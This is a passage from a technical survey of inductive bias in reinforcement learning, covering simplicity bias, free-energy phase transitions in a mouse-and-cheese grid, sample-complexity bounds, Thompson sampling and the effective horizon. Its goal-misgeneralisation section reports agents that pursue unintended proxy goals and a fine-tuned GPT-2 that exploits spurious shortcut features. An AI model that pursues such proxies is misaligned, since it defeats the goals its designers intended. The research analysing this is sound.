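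This shows that the network has a simplicity bias, but the bias might not be why networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* by changing the bias while keeping the rest of the network the same. In networks whose units respond along an S-shaped curve, drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution weakens the bias. They trained a strongly biased and a weakly biased network on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made any errors on them, then tested both on the other 64. The weakly biased network did significantly worse when the target function was simple. Both did badly on very complex targets. A third learner, which picked at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fitted the training data, did no better than chance.

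The weakly biased network still had a strong bias by ordinary standards, since its simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one. But this bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. To offset that growth, each function's probability has to halve with each bit. The strongly biased network came close to this, so every level of complexity had about the same total probability. A small shortfall per bit compounds, so if each bit divided the probability by 1.5 instead of 2, functions of 110 bits would together be about three trillion times as likely as functions of 10 bits.

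Researchers still disagree about how to measure simplicity in larger networks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, point out that description length is hard to compute for a neural network, and that many measures based on parameters change when the same function is written with different parameters. They instead measure how high a polynomial degree is needed to fit the network's output along a straight line between two data points. Across 27 training configurations of an image classifier, this measure tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change. In some fine-tuned image models, greater sharpness even went with a smaller gap. So evidence that training favours simple functions under one measure may not hold under another.

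### From rewards to a posterior over policies

These experiments concern supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. Singular learning theory is a Bayesian account of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

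A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete run of the agent. Its cost $g(\tau)$ is the best expected return from the starting state minus the return the agent got. The average cost of a policy with parameters $w$ is its regret $G(w)$. Elliott and colleagues turn costs into probabilities by making probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, so a policy with estimated regret $G_n(w)$ over $n$ trajectories gets a likelihood of $e^{-nG_n(w)}$.

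Most of those trajectories come from earlier versions of the policy, which took different actions. The estimate $G_n(w)$ corrects for this by multiplying each trajectory's cost by the ratio of its probability under $w$ to its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's own probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so the calculation needs only the action probabilities. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior $\varphi(w)$ gives the posterior

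$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where $D_n$ is the data and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The theory compares regions of parameter settings because a single setting has no posterior weight. The weight of the region around a policy depends on the policy's regret and on how many nearby settings do almost as well. Around a local minimum of regret, the volume of settings whose regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. With one parameter and regret $w^2$, the settings within $\varepsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If ten parameters out of a million affect the regret in this way and the rest have no effect, $\lambda = 5$. A policy with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that most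 small changes to the network leave its regret almost unchanged.

After $n$ trajectories, settings with much more than $1/n$ of extra regret have almost no posterior weight. Putting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ into the volume formula gives the region a weight of about $e^{-nG_n} n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy,

$$F_n \approx nG_n + \lambda \log n ,$$

and the region with the lowest free energy has the most weight. The cost of regret grows in proportion to $n$, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy can therefore have the lower free energy at first and lose its lead later.

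Suppose that a simple policy has $\delta G$ more regret than a complex one, and that the complex policy's coefficient is higher by $\delta\lambda$. The two have equal free energy at the critical sample size $n^*$, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

With $\delta\lambda = 20$ and $\delta G = 0.05$, the ratio $\delta\lambda/\delta G$ is 400 and the critical size $n^*$ is about 3,200 trajectories. After 1,000 trajectories, the simple policy's extra regret adds 50 to its free energy, but the complex policy's extra complexity adds 138, so the simple policy has about $e^{88}$ times as much weight. After 10,000 trajectories, these penalties are 500 and 184, so the complex policy has far more weight. Near $n^*$, about 200 more trajectories change the odds from 80 to 1 in favour of the simple policy to 80 to 1 against it. The theory therefore predicts long periods with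 little change, separated by sudden switches to policies with less regret and more complexity.

### A mouse looking for cheese

Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in an 11 × 11 grid where an agent, drawn as a mouse, gets a discounted reward for reaching cheese. The mouse and cheese can occupy $121 \times 120 = 14{,}520$ combinations of cells, few enough to calculate the regret exactly. The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained by REINFORCE, a basic method that raises the probability of actions that led to reward.

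The cheese appears at a random place with probability $\alpha$ and in the top-left corner with probability $1-\alpha$. For intermediate values of $\alpha$, training typically went through several phases. In phase 1, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In phase 2b, it took a shortest route to the top-left corner and passed through the cheese if it lay on the way. In phase 3, it went straight to the cheese. In another possible phase, 2a, the mouse takes a shortest route to the corner and ignores the cheese.

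At each transition, regret rapidly dropped and the estimated learning coefficient rapidly rose. To estimate the coefficient, the researchers randomly perturbed the parameters near their trained values, measured the average rise in regret, and multiplied it by 1,000. The table gives their results for 25 independent runs with $\alpha = 0.6$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.98$.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
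|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2b | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The perturbations thus lower expected return by about 0.03 for a phase-1 policy and about 0.33 for a phase-3 policy. The researchers chose these values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ because they produced both transitions in the largest share of runs, so the table does not show how common the full sequence is. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7 and $\gamma = 0.99$, every run skipped phase 2b. The coefficient also fell gradually during phase 3, although the policy hardly changed. It therefore measures how the network represents a policy as well as what the policy does.

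The timing of the transitions only partly supports the theory. Across runs with several values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, a simple formula predicted the number of training steps from phase 1 to phase 2b to within about 9%. In this formula, raising $\gamma$ from 0.97 to 0.99 adds about 1,000 steps. That fits the theory, because a patient agent loses less by taking a roundabout route, which makes $\delta G$ smaller. But raising $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.7 also adds about 200 steps, even though Elliott and colleagues reason that a larger $\alpha$ should strengthen the incentive to leave phase 1.

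### What connects the posterior to gradient descent

The theorem behind the free-energy formula assumes that no trajectory returns more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in the grid, where every move has a fixed result. It fails for a slot machine that pays one coin half the time, because a lucky play returns 1 while the best expected return is 0.5. The policies of phases 1 and 2b must also meet a condition that limits how much the regret estimates vary. The theorem guarantees this condition for policies with the lowest possible regret, but other policies need a case-by-case check.

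The formula is also asymptotic. It omits terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, including the contribution of the prior $\varphi$, and Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior can delay or remove a transition. The figure of 3,200 trajectories therefore illustrates a trade-off and is not a finite-sample guarantee.

A larger gap is that training does not draw policies from this posterior. Gradient descent starts from one setting of the parameters and changes it in small steps. Some evidence suggests that the difference is minor for supervised learning. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the work on Boolean functions, reports that, to a first approximation, gradient descent finds each function as often as the Bayesian posterior predicts. Elliott and colleagues show that the gradient of $G_n$ matches a standard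 training update, but leave open how the results of training relate to the posterior.

In reinforcement learning, the policy that gradient descent learns can differ greatly from the one a Bayesian posterior favours. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer transformer that is shown two chains of linked points and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write down intermediate points, but only the final answer earns a reward. The model could earn nearly full reward by following the links directly or by wandering back and forth until it reached the end. They proved that training leads to the direct method if enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. If almost none do and the chains are long, the model's behaviour stays essentially unchanged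 even after exponentially many steps. A posterior of the kind that Elliott and colleagues use should eventually favour the direct method in both cases, since it has lower regret. Gradient descent also needs a path to that method, which the easy problems provide.

### When the simple policy has the wrong goal

If training had stopped in phase 2b, the mouse would have gone competently to the corner but often missed the cheese, because only 29% of random placements put the cheese on the way there. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the mouse would therefore fail in more than 40% of training levels, and a designer would notice. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it would succeed in 99.3% of training levels but still fail in 71% of levels where the cheese is placed at random.

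Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. In another game, the agents needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for the chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this delayed their reward.

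Small changes to the training levels can greatly change what an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated an experiment with a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. The agent learned to run to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. An agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went for coins anywhere.

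The free-energy formula can explain this. If the coin is always at the end, running right and seeking the coin have the same regret, so $\delta G = 0$ and the simpler policy keeps its advantage however long training lasts. If the two goals require different behavior in a fraction $\alpha$ of levels, and pursuing the wrong goal adds an average regret of $c$ in each of those levels, then $\delta G = \alpha c$. With $\delta\lambda = 20$ again and $c = 0.5$, the critical sample size is the same 3,200 trajectories as before when $\alpha = 0.1$, but about 43,000 when $\alpha = 0.01$. The coin and maze experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because nobody measured the learning coefficients of the competing policies.

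*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about simplicity. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. A policy that pursues the wrong goal but fails in only a fraction $\alpha$ of levels loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so training may stop there if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and a simplicity bias would explain why it happens when the wrong goal is simpler to pursue.

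Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the training levels as the agent learns. A second program looks for levels in which the agent's regret is high, so an agent that ignores the cheese keeps meeting levels where the cheese is away from the corner. They prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for the intended goal, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets later. In their grid experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less often than agents trained on a fixed mixture, but still did so in some cases. The method works only if designers can produce levels before deployment where the two goals require different behaviour, and if the reward is correct in those levels.

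The same calculation applies to rare hazards. Suppose one training level in a thousand contains a trap that reduces the reward from 1 to 0. A policy that ignores the trap has only 0.001 more regret than one that avoids it. If avoiding the trap adds 20 to the learning coefficient, the critical sample size is about 250,000 trajectories. About 250 of those contain the trap, and an agent that can't be reset may not survive the first one.

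More data does not always lead to the intended rule, either. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) study a similar trade-off in supervised learning, where a more complex rule takes a fixed number of extra bits to describe. If a better rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per label, the savings match the extra length after 10,000 examples. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, its shape was the intended clue, and small watermarks revealed which source the image came from. The networks changed which clues they used in the order predicted by total description length. More data first moved them from colour to shape, which made them more reliable on new sources. When the watermarks allowed more accurate predictions than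 shape alone, enough data moved the networks from shape to memorised watermarks, which did not help on a new source.

### Which features language models pick up

A text feature that looks complicated to a person may be easy for a language model to use if the model learned to detect it in pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters with GPT-2, a small early language model. The model continued film reviews and got a reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature, and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10. The word "review" after the rating was a spurious feature that appeared in the same training prompts as the target.

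Cruz and colleagues measured how easily GPT-2 could detect a target feature and a spurious one. For each feature, they trained a classifier on the model's internal representations and counted the bits needed to transmit the feature's labels with the classifier's help. When both features always appeared together in training, the fine-tuned model tended to rely on the easier one. The researchers then added counterexamples, which were prompts that had the spurious feature without the target. When the target was the easiest to detect, the model needed no counterexamples to do well on new prompts that had only the spurious feature. In harder tasks, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% or 50% of the training prompts.

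These results come from one old model family, tested on one pair of features at a time, and Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which training failed to produce a good policy. The 50% figure, from a task based on counting spaces, is weak evidence that the model learned the target. With that many counterexamples, only a quarter of the training prompts had the target, and reward fell sharply on new prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt said. That rule earns full reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, so the counterexamples may have replaced one shortcut with another.

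## How assumptions about structure cut the number of interactions needed

An agent that can recover from every mistake loses only time and some reward by exploring. How much it loses depends heavily on what it assumes about its environment.

Suppose a combination lock has 4 buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row, so there are $4^{20}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, possible sequences. An episode is one attempt of 20 presses, with a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. A learner that sees only the final reward can rule out one sequence per failed attempt, so it should expect to try about half of the sequences.

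Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that no learning algorithm can avoid this problem in every environment. For every algorithm, there is a deterministic environment with $K$ actions and $L$ steps per episode where the algorithm needs at least $L(\lceil K^L/2 \rceil - 1)$ steps to have an even chance of finding the best policy.

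With a display that shows how many correct presses the learner has made in a row, and resets to zero after a wrong press, the learner has only 80 combinations of position and button to try (20 positions × 4 buttons). If it records what it has tried and heads for an untried combination in every episode, it opens the lock within 80 episodes. This matches the general limit for R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every untried action as if it led to the highest possible reward. In an environment with $S$ states, $K$ actions, episodes of $L$ steps and no randomness, R-MAX needs at most $SKL$ steps, which here is $20 \times 4 \times 20 = 1{,}600$ presses, or 80 episodes.

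The display would not help a learner that pressed buttons at random, since its chance of opening the lock would still be one in $4^{20}$ per episode. The systematic learner benefits because it has an inductive bias, the assumption that a button has the same effect whenever the display shows the same number, regardless of earlier presses. If each button's effect depended on the whole history of presses, the learner would face about $3.7 \times 10^{11}$ distinct situations instead of 20, and its record would be almost useless.

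### What the main results assume

In most environments the same action can have different results, so a learner has to repeat it to find out how good it is on average. Theorists therefore study sample complexity, the number of steps or episodes after which an algorithm's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys such results. The table compares two of them with the results for environments without randomness. The last two rows leave out constants and logarithms and allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so $\varepsilon$ is a loss out of a maximum total reward of $L$.

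| What the learner can rely on | Interactions needed |
|---|---|
| Actions have fixed results, but only the final reward is informative | about $LK^L/2$ steps |
| Actions have fixed results, and the learner recognises each of $S$ states | $SKL$ steps |
| Results are random, and the learner recognises each of $S$ states | $SKL^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| Results are random, and rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features | $d^3L^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |

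For a problem the size of the lock, with $\varepsilon = 1$ out of a possible 20, the third row gives 640,000 episodes. This is far fewer than a trillion, but 8,000 times as many as for a lock whose buttons always work the same way.

The number of states does not appear in the last row, because what the learner finds out in one state carries over to every state with similar features. With a million states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, the third row gives $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ episodes, while the fourth gives $1.6 \times 10^8$ if ten features are enough. This reduction depends on having the right features. Steier warns that applying the linear result to whatever features a deep network has learned may give misleading confidence. He suggests fitting value estimates to data from a random policy and checking whether their inconsistencies on fresh data grow with the horizon.

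A learner that works from a fixed set of records cannot collect the data it is missing, so it must also assume that the records cover the states the best policy would visit. It needs more data as this coverage gets worse. If the records miss some of those states entirely, more records of the same kind do not help, however simple the environment is.

These results count episodes, which assumes that the agent is reset after each one. Without resets, the time needed to recover from a mistake adds to the regret. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) cite a lower bound on worst-case regret over $T$ steps that grows like $\sqrt{DSKT}$. $D$ is the environment's diameter, roughly the time an efficient agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, and it is infinite if the environment contains a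 trap.

### Thompson sampling

All the assumptions in the table concern which environments are possible. A prior also specifies how likely each one is. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, call these two kinds of information hard and soft knowledge. They observe that almost all earlier regret bounds depended only on hard knowledge, while their own bound depends on both.

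Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simple way to use a prior. At each step the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates the posterior with the result. The probability that it chooses an action therefore equals the posterior probability that the action is best.

The slot-machine player who gave up on the new machine after one failure would have done better with Thompson sampling. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the new machine pays more often than the old one is 1/4 after that failure. The player would therefore try the new machine again on a quarter of plays, and that fraction would soon rise because the new machine was better.

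Russo and Van Roy consider an agent that chooses repeatedly among $K$ actions whose results do not depend on earlier choices. Rewards lie within a range of 1. Let $p(a)$ be the prior probability that action $a$ is the best one, and let

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

be the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about which action is best. The expected regret of Thompson sampling over $T$ steps is then at most

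$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,K\,H\,T}\,.$$

In their proof, Russo and Van Roy divide the square of each step's expected regret by the information the step is expected to give about the best action. For Thompson sampling this ratio is never more than $K/2$. The agent picks each action with the probability that it is best, so its expected regret is large only if learning that an action was best would greatly change the reward expected from it. In that case, trying the action is informative. The total information gained cannot exceed $H$, the initial uncertainty about the best action. Total regret is greatest when every step gives the same amount of information, $H/T$, and adding up $T$ steps with regret $\sqrt{KH/2T}$ gives the bound.

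With ten actions and a uniform prior, $H = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and the bound for 1,000 steps is about 107 out of a possible 1,000. If one action has 90% of the prior and the other nine share the rest equally, $H$ falls to about 0.54 and the bound to about 52.

The entropy bound is less useful for short tasks. An agent that always took the favoured action would lose at most 0.1 per step on average, which is a better guarantee for tasks under about 270 steps. The bound may also be well above the real regret. Russo and Van Roy cite a proof that for some priors no algorithm can average less regret than $\sqrt{KT}/20$, but with these numbers that lower limit is only 5.

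The entropy measures only uncertainty about which action is best. An agent unsure of every action's payout rate but certain how the actions rank would have $H = 0$ and no regret.

The factor $K$ reflects the worst case, in which trying one action reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 1,000 actions and a uniform prior over which is best. For 1,000 steps, the general bound is about 1,860, which is useless because the agent cannot lose more than 1,000. If each action's average reward is instead a weighted sum of five known features with unknown weights, 5 replaces the factor $K$ and the bound falls to 131.

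More detailed feedback also lowers the bound. An agent that funds 5 of 20 projects has 15,504 possible combinations. If it sees only the average return of the five, the linear version of the bound is about 310 over 1,000 steps. If it sees each funded project's return separately, and the projects are independent, the bound falls to about 62.

In a changing environment, the agent never finishes learning which action is best. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) extends the argument to this case by replacing $H$ with an entropy rate, which measures how much new uncertainty about the best action each step adds. Environments with traps are harder. Leike and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than $T$ in them, but only by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

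### When the prior is wrong

The bound of 52 is on regret averaged over the prior. Even if the prior is right, the favoured action is suboptimal in 10% of cases, and the bound allows an average regret of about 520 in those cases. If the prior is wrong, such cases may be much more common.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, limit what this can cost. Suppose that nature draws the agent's problem from a distribution $P$, while the agent runs Thompson sampling with a different prior $P'$. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total-variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ give to any event. Compared with Thompson sampling that uses $P$, the agent loses at most

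$$2\,T^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}\cdot B$$

in expected total reward, where $B$ is the greatest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions.

One factor of $T$ arises because the wrong prior can change the agent's choice at any step. It does so with an average probability of at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ per step, so over $T$ steps the agent's history differs from the well-informed agent's with probability at most $2T\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. The other factor arises because an agent whose history differs can lose up to $B$ at each of the $T$ steps.

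For a task of 10 steps with $B = 1$ and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of 10. For 1,000 steps, the bound is 20,000, which is twenty times the total reward available. The bound is informative only if the distance is below $1/(2T)$, so for 1,000 steps the probabilities that the two priors assign to any event must differ by less than 0.0005.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that the $T^2$ factor cannot be avoided in general, by constructing pairs of priors for which the loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}T^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. However, their construction has many more actions than steps, and the total variation distance between the priors is much smaller than $1/T$. An agent with ten actions and 1,000 steps has time to learn that the action it favours gives low reward, so it may lose much less than the formula allows.

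Simchowitz and colleagues note that for very long tasks, the prior only needs to give the truth some positive weight. They contrast this with a news website that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. That is too few for the site to correct its prior during one visit, but it can learn a better prior from thousands of visitors.

Learning a prior well enough for the guarantee to be useful takes many earlier tasks. When each action either gives a reward or doesn't, and the reward probabilities are independent, the number of earlier tasks required grows in proportion to $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the learned prior and the true one. If tasks become twice as long, this distance must shrink by a factor of four to keep the guaranteed loss constant, which requires sixteen times as many earlier tasks.

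In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per task, the actions came in two groups of three with strongly correlated payoffs. The performance of agents that learned only the average payoffs from earlier tasks levelled off well below that of agents that also learned the correlations. With 5,000 tasks set aside for exploration, the agents that learned both performed nearly as well as one that had the correct prior from the start.

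### The effective horizon

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to represent the policy or the value estimates, often works without any of these techniques. The standard algorithms explore largely at random, which in the worst case takes a number of steps exponential in $L$. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan wanted to know why these algorithms succeed anyway, and why they fail in other cases.

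One can score an action by the average return of an agent that takes it and then follows the random policy, which takes every action with equal probability, for the rest of the episode. In a surprising number of environments, the highest-scoring action is also the best action for an agent that plays perfectly afterward.

Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm around this, called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. To choose its first action, GORP goes through every sequence of $k$ actions, tries each one in $m$ episodes that continue at random, and averages the returns. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the procedure for the second action, and so on to the end. This takes $L$ rounds of $K^k m$ episodes with $L$ steps each, so the total number of steps is

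$$L^2 K^k m = L^2 K^{\,k+\log_K m}.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest value of $k + \log_K m$ for which GORP finds an optimal policy with probability at least one half. It replaces the full horizon $L$ in the exponent and measures roughly how far ahead a learner has to search exhaustively before random play is good enough for evaluating the rest.

The original combination lock has an effective horizon of about 20, no better than the full horizon, because random play almost never opens the lock, even after a correct first press. Suppose instead that the lock gave one point at the end for every correct press before the first mistake. A correct first press would then score at least 1, and a wrong one 0. GORP could find each correct press by trying each of the four buttons once, with $k = 1$ and $m = 1$. The effective horizon would be 1, and GORP would need 1,600 steps in total, or 80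 episodes, without any display. It would need so few because of an assumption about the reward, whereas the systematic learner relied on recognising its position.

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. To calculate the bounds, the researchers used a program to tabulate every state in each environment, in some cases tens of millions. They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment.

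Acting greedily on the random policy's scores was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. The table compares how well several bounds predicted the number of steps that PPO needed. The planning-window bound uses rewards only as far ahead as needed to identify the best action.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation | Typical error | Accuracy on success or failure |
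|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | factor of 72 billion | 63% |
| Systematic exploration ($SKL$) | 0.26 | factor of 20 | 67% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | factor of 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | factor of 31 | 86% |
| Steps that DQN needed | 0.77 | factor of 2.3 | 85% |

The correlations and typical errors cover only environments that PPO solved. PPO succeeded in 61% of all the environments, so always predicting success would be right 61% of the time, and the worst-case bound is barely more accurate. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated for every bound, because the researchers chose each cut-off between predicted success and failure to fit the results. For DQN, the effective horizon again reached 86% accuracy, but the planning window and one other older bound reached 85%.

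The effective horizon is more useful for ranking environments than for predicting how many steps an agent needs to learn. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, Laidlaw and colleagues put the effective horizon at no more than 10.2. That implies learning takes up to about 180 million steps, compared with a worst-case figure of about $10^{25}$. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

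Changing the reward or the starting policy changes the effective horizon, so the effective horizon can also predict whether such changes help. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. In 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. These correlations are modest, and for DQN the planning window was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70.

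A pretrained policy can replace random play, acting as an inductive bias about what to try. If it pressed the right button on the combination lock 90% of the time, it would open the lock in about 12% of attempts. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 of the environments. They found that the effective horizon accurately predicted the effect on training time, while the older bounds either ignored the starting policy or gave very inaccurate predictions.

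### Later tests

The original definition covers only environments without randomness, and calculating the value it defines requires a table of every state. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) estimated this value by simulation even for random trees with at most 122 states, and left out the environments with random transitions, where the estimate was hard to compute.

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, added randomness to the same 155 environments by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's scores still got at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the best.

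GORP fails in such environments because it learns a fixed sequence of actions and cannot respond to chance events. The follow-up replaced it with SQIRL, which also explores at random but trains a neural network to predict the scores, so it can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. The amount of data SQIRL needs still depends on a version of the effective horizon, $k + \log_K(1/\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the scores of the best and next-best actions after looking $k$ steps ahead. With four actions, $k = 1$ and a gap of 0.1, this comes to about 4.3. Halving the gap adds 1 to the horizon, which quadruples the data needed.

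Of the 155 environments, PPO solved 96, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL never succeeded where both PPO and DQN failed. In environments that both algorithms in a pair solved, the rank correlation between their training times was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN. In six full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two.

This is decent evidence that PPO often succeeds for the reason the theory gives, but only the Atari games tested the theory on new problems. SQIRL also had help, because the researchers chose the values of $k$ and $m$ separately for each environment to solve it with the least data. Even so, PPO solved 27 more environments than SQIRL. The theory must therefore leave out some of what makes PPO work. One candidate is a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to another, which the original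 effective horizon does not include.

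## Experiments on priors and the speed of learning

An agent's bias affects which data it collects, so most experiments comparing agents with different biases fix the number of interactions and let the data differ.

### Replacing hand-built parts

Many agents that learn Atari games from the screen include parts that people designed for those games. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) replaced four of these parts with ones that adapt during training. They started with an agent that had all four adaptive parts, replaced one at a time with its hand-designed version, and trained each agent eight times on each of 57 games.

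| Part | Hand-built version | Adaptive version | Better on Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Clip each reward to between −1 and 1 | Keep the rewards and rescale the value estimates | Hand-built, clearly |
| Discount factor | Fix it in advance | Learn it | Adaptive, slightly |
| Length of an action | Repeat every action four times | Learn how often to repeat, up to six times | Hand-built, slightly |
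| Screen | Show small grey images, four at a time | Show full-size colour images to a network with memory | Adaptive |

Reward clipping makes 1,000 points count the same as 1 point, so the agent learns to score often, whatever each score is worth. This is the wrong objective, but it apparently guides learning well in many Atari games. In a few, such as Centipede, it left agents stuck with poor policies.

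Discounting also gives the agent a slightly wrong objective, since players of these games want the highest total score. Yet agents trained on undiscounted rewards did very poorly. In a toy problem with nine states in a row, Hessel and colleagues judged agents by their undiscounted average reward, but after 5,000 steps the best agents were still those with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9. An agent that started at 0.95 and could adjust its discount factor learned to lower it and matched the best fixed setting.

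Hessel and colleagues then moved the fully adaptive agent and the fully hand-built one to 28 simulated control tasks without retuning either. The adaptive agent did much better on average and also beat, in aggregate, an agent that another team had tuned for those tasks. This is good evidence that the Atari settings transfer badly as a package, but it does not show which part was responsible. Clipping, the hand-built part that had helped most on Atari, had no effect because rewards in the control tasks already lie between 0 and 1.

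### Rankings with little and much data

*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) finds that the ranking of Atari agents can reverse with more data, as it does for convolutional networks and vision transformers. Researchers compare these agents after either 200 million frames or 100,000 interactions, about a 500-fold difference in experience if the agent acts once every four frames.

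Three of the algorithms (C51, QRDQN and IQN) estimate the whole probability distribution of the reward that will follow each action. An older one, the dueling network, estimates only the average, which it splits into how good the situation is and how much each action adds. The algorithms that learn distributions do better with 200 million frames, but the dueling network did better after 100,000 interactions. Its median score across games was then 0.23, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, compared with 0.09 for C51, 0.08 for QRDQN and 0.05 for IQN.

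Researchers who assumed that the best algorithm with abundant data was also the best with limited data compared their new methods against the wrong baselines. One such method, DRQ, adds altered copies of the screen images to a dueling network. Its designers reported an 82% improvement over an agent that learns distributions, but Korkmaz puts the improvement over the plain dueling network at 11%.

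The reversal is less clear when mean scores are compared. After 100,000 interactions, C51 has a slightly higher mean than the dueling network (0.31 against 0.29), so the dueling network's lead depends on using the median or the weakest games. Korkmaz also ran the older algorithms with DRQ's settings, which may suit the dueling network best because DRQ is built on it.

A theorem about simpler agents shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose an agent estimates values as weighted sums of $d$ features. In the hardest environments, its regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is, apart from constants and logarithms,

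$$H\left(d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I K\right),$$

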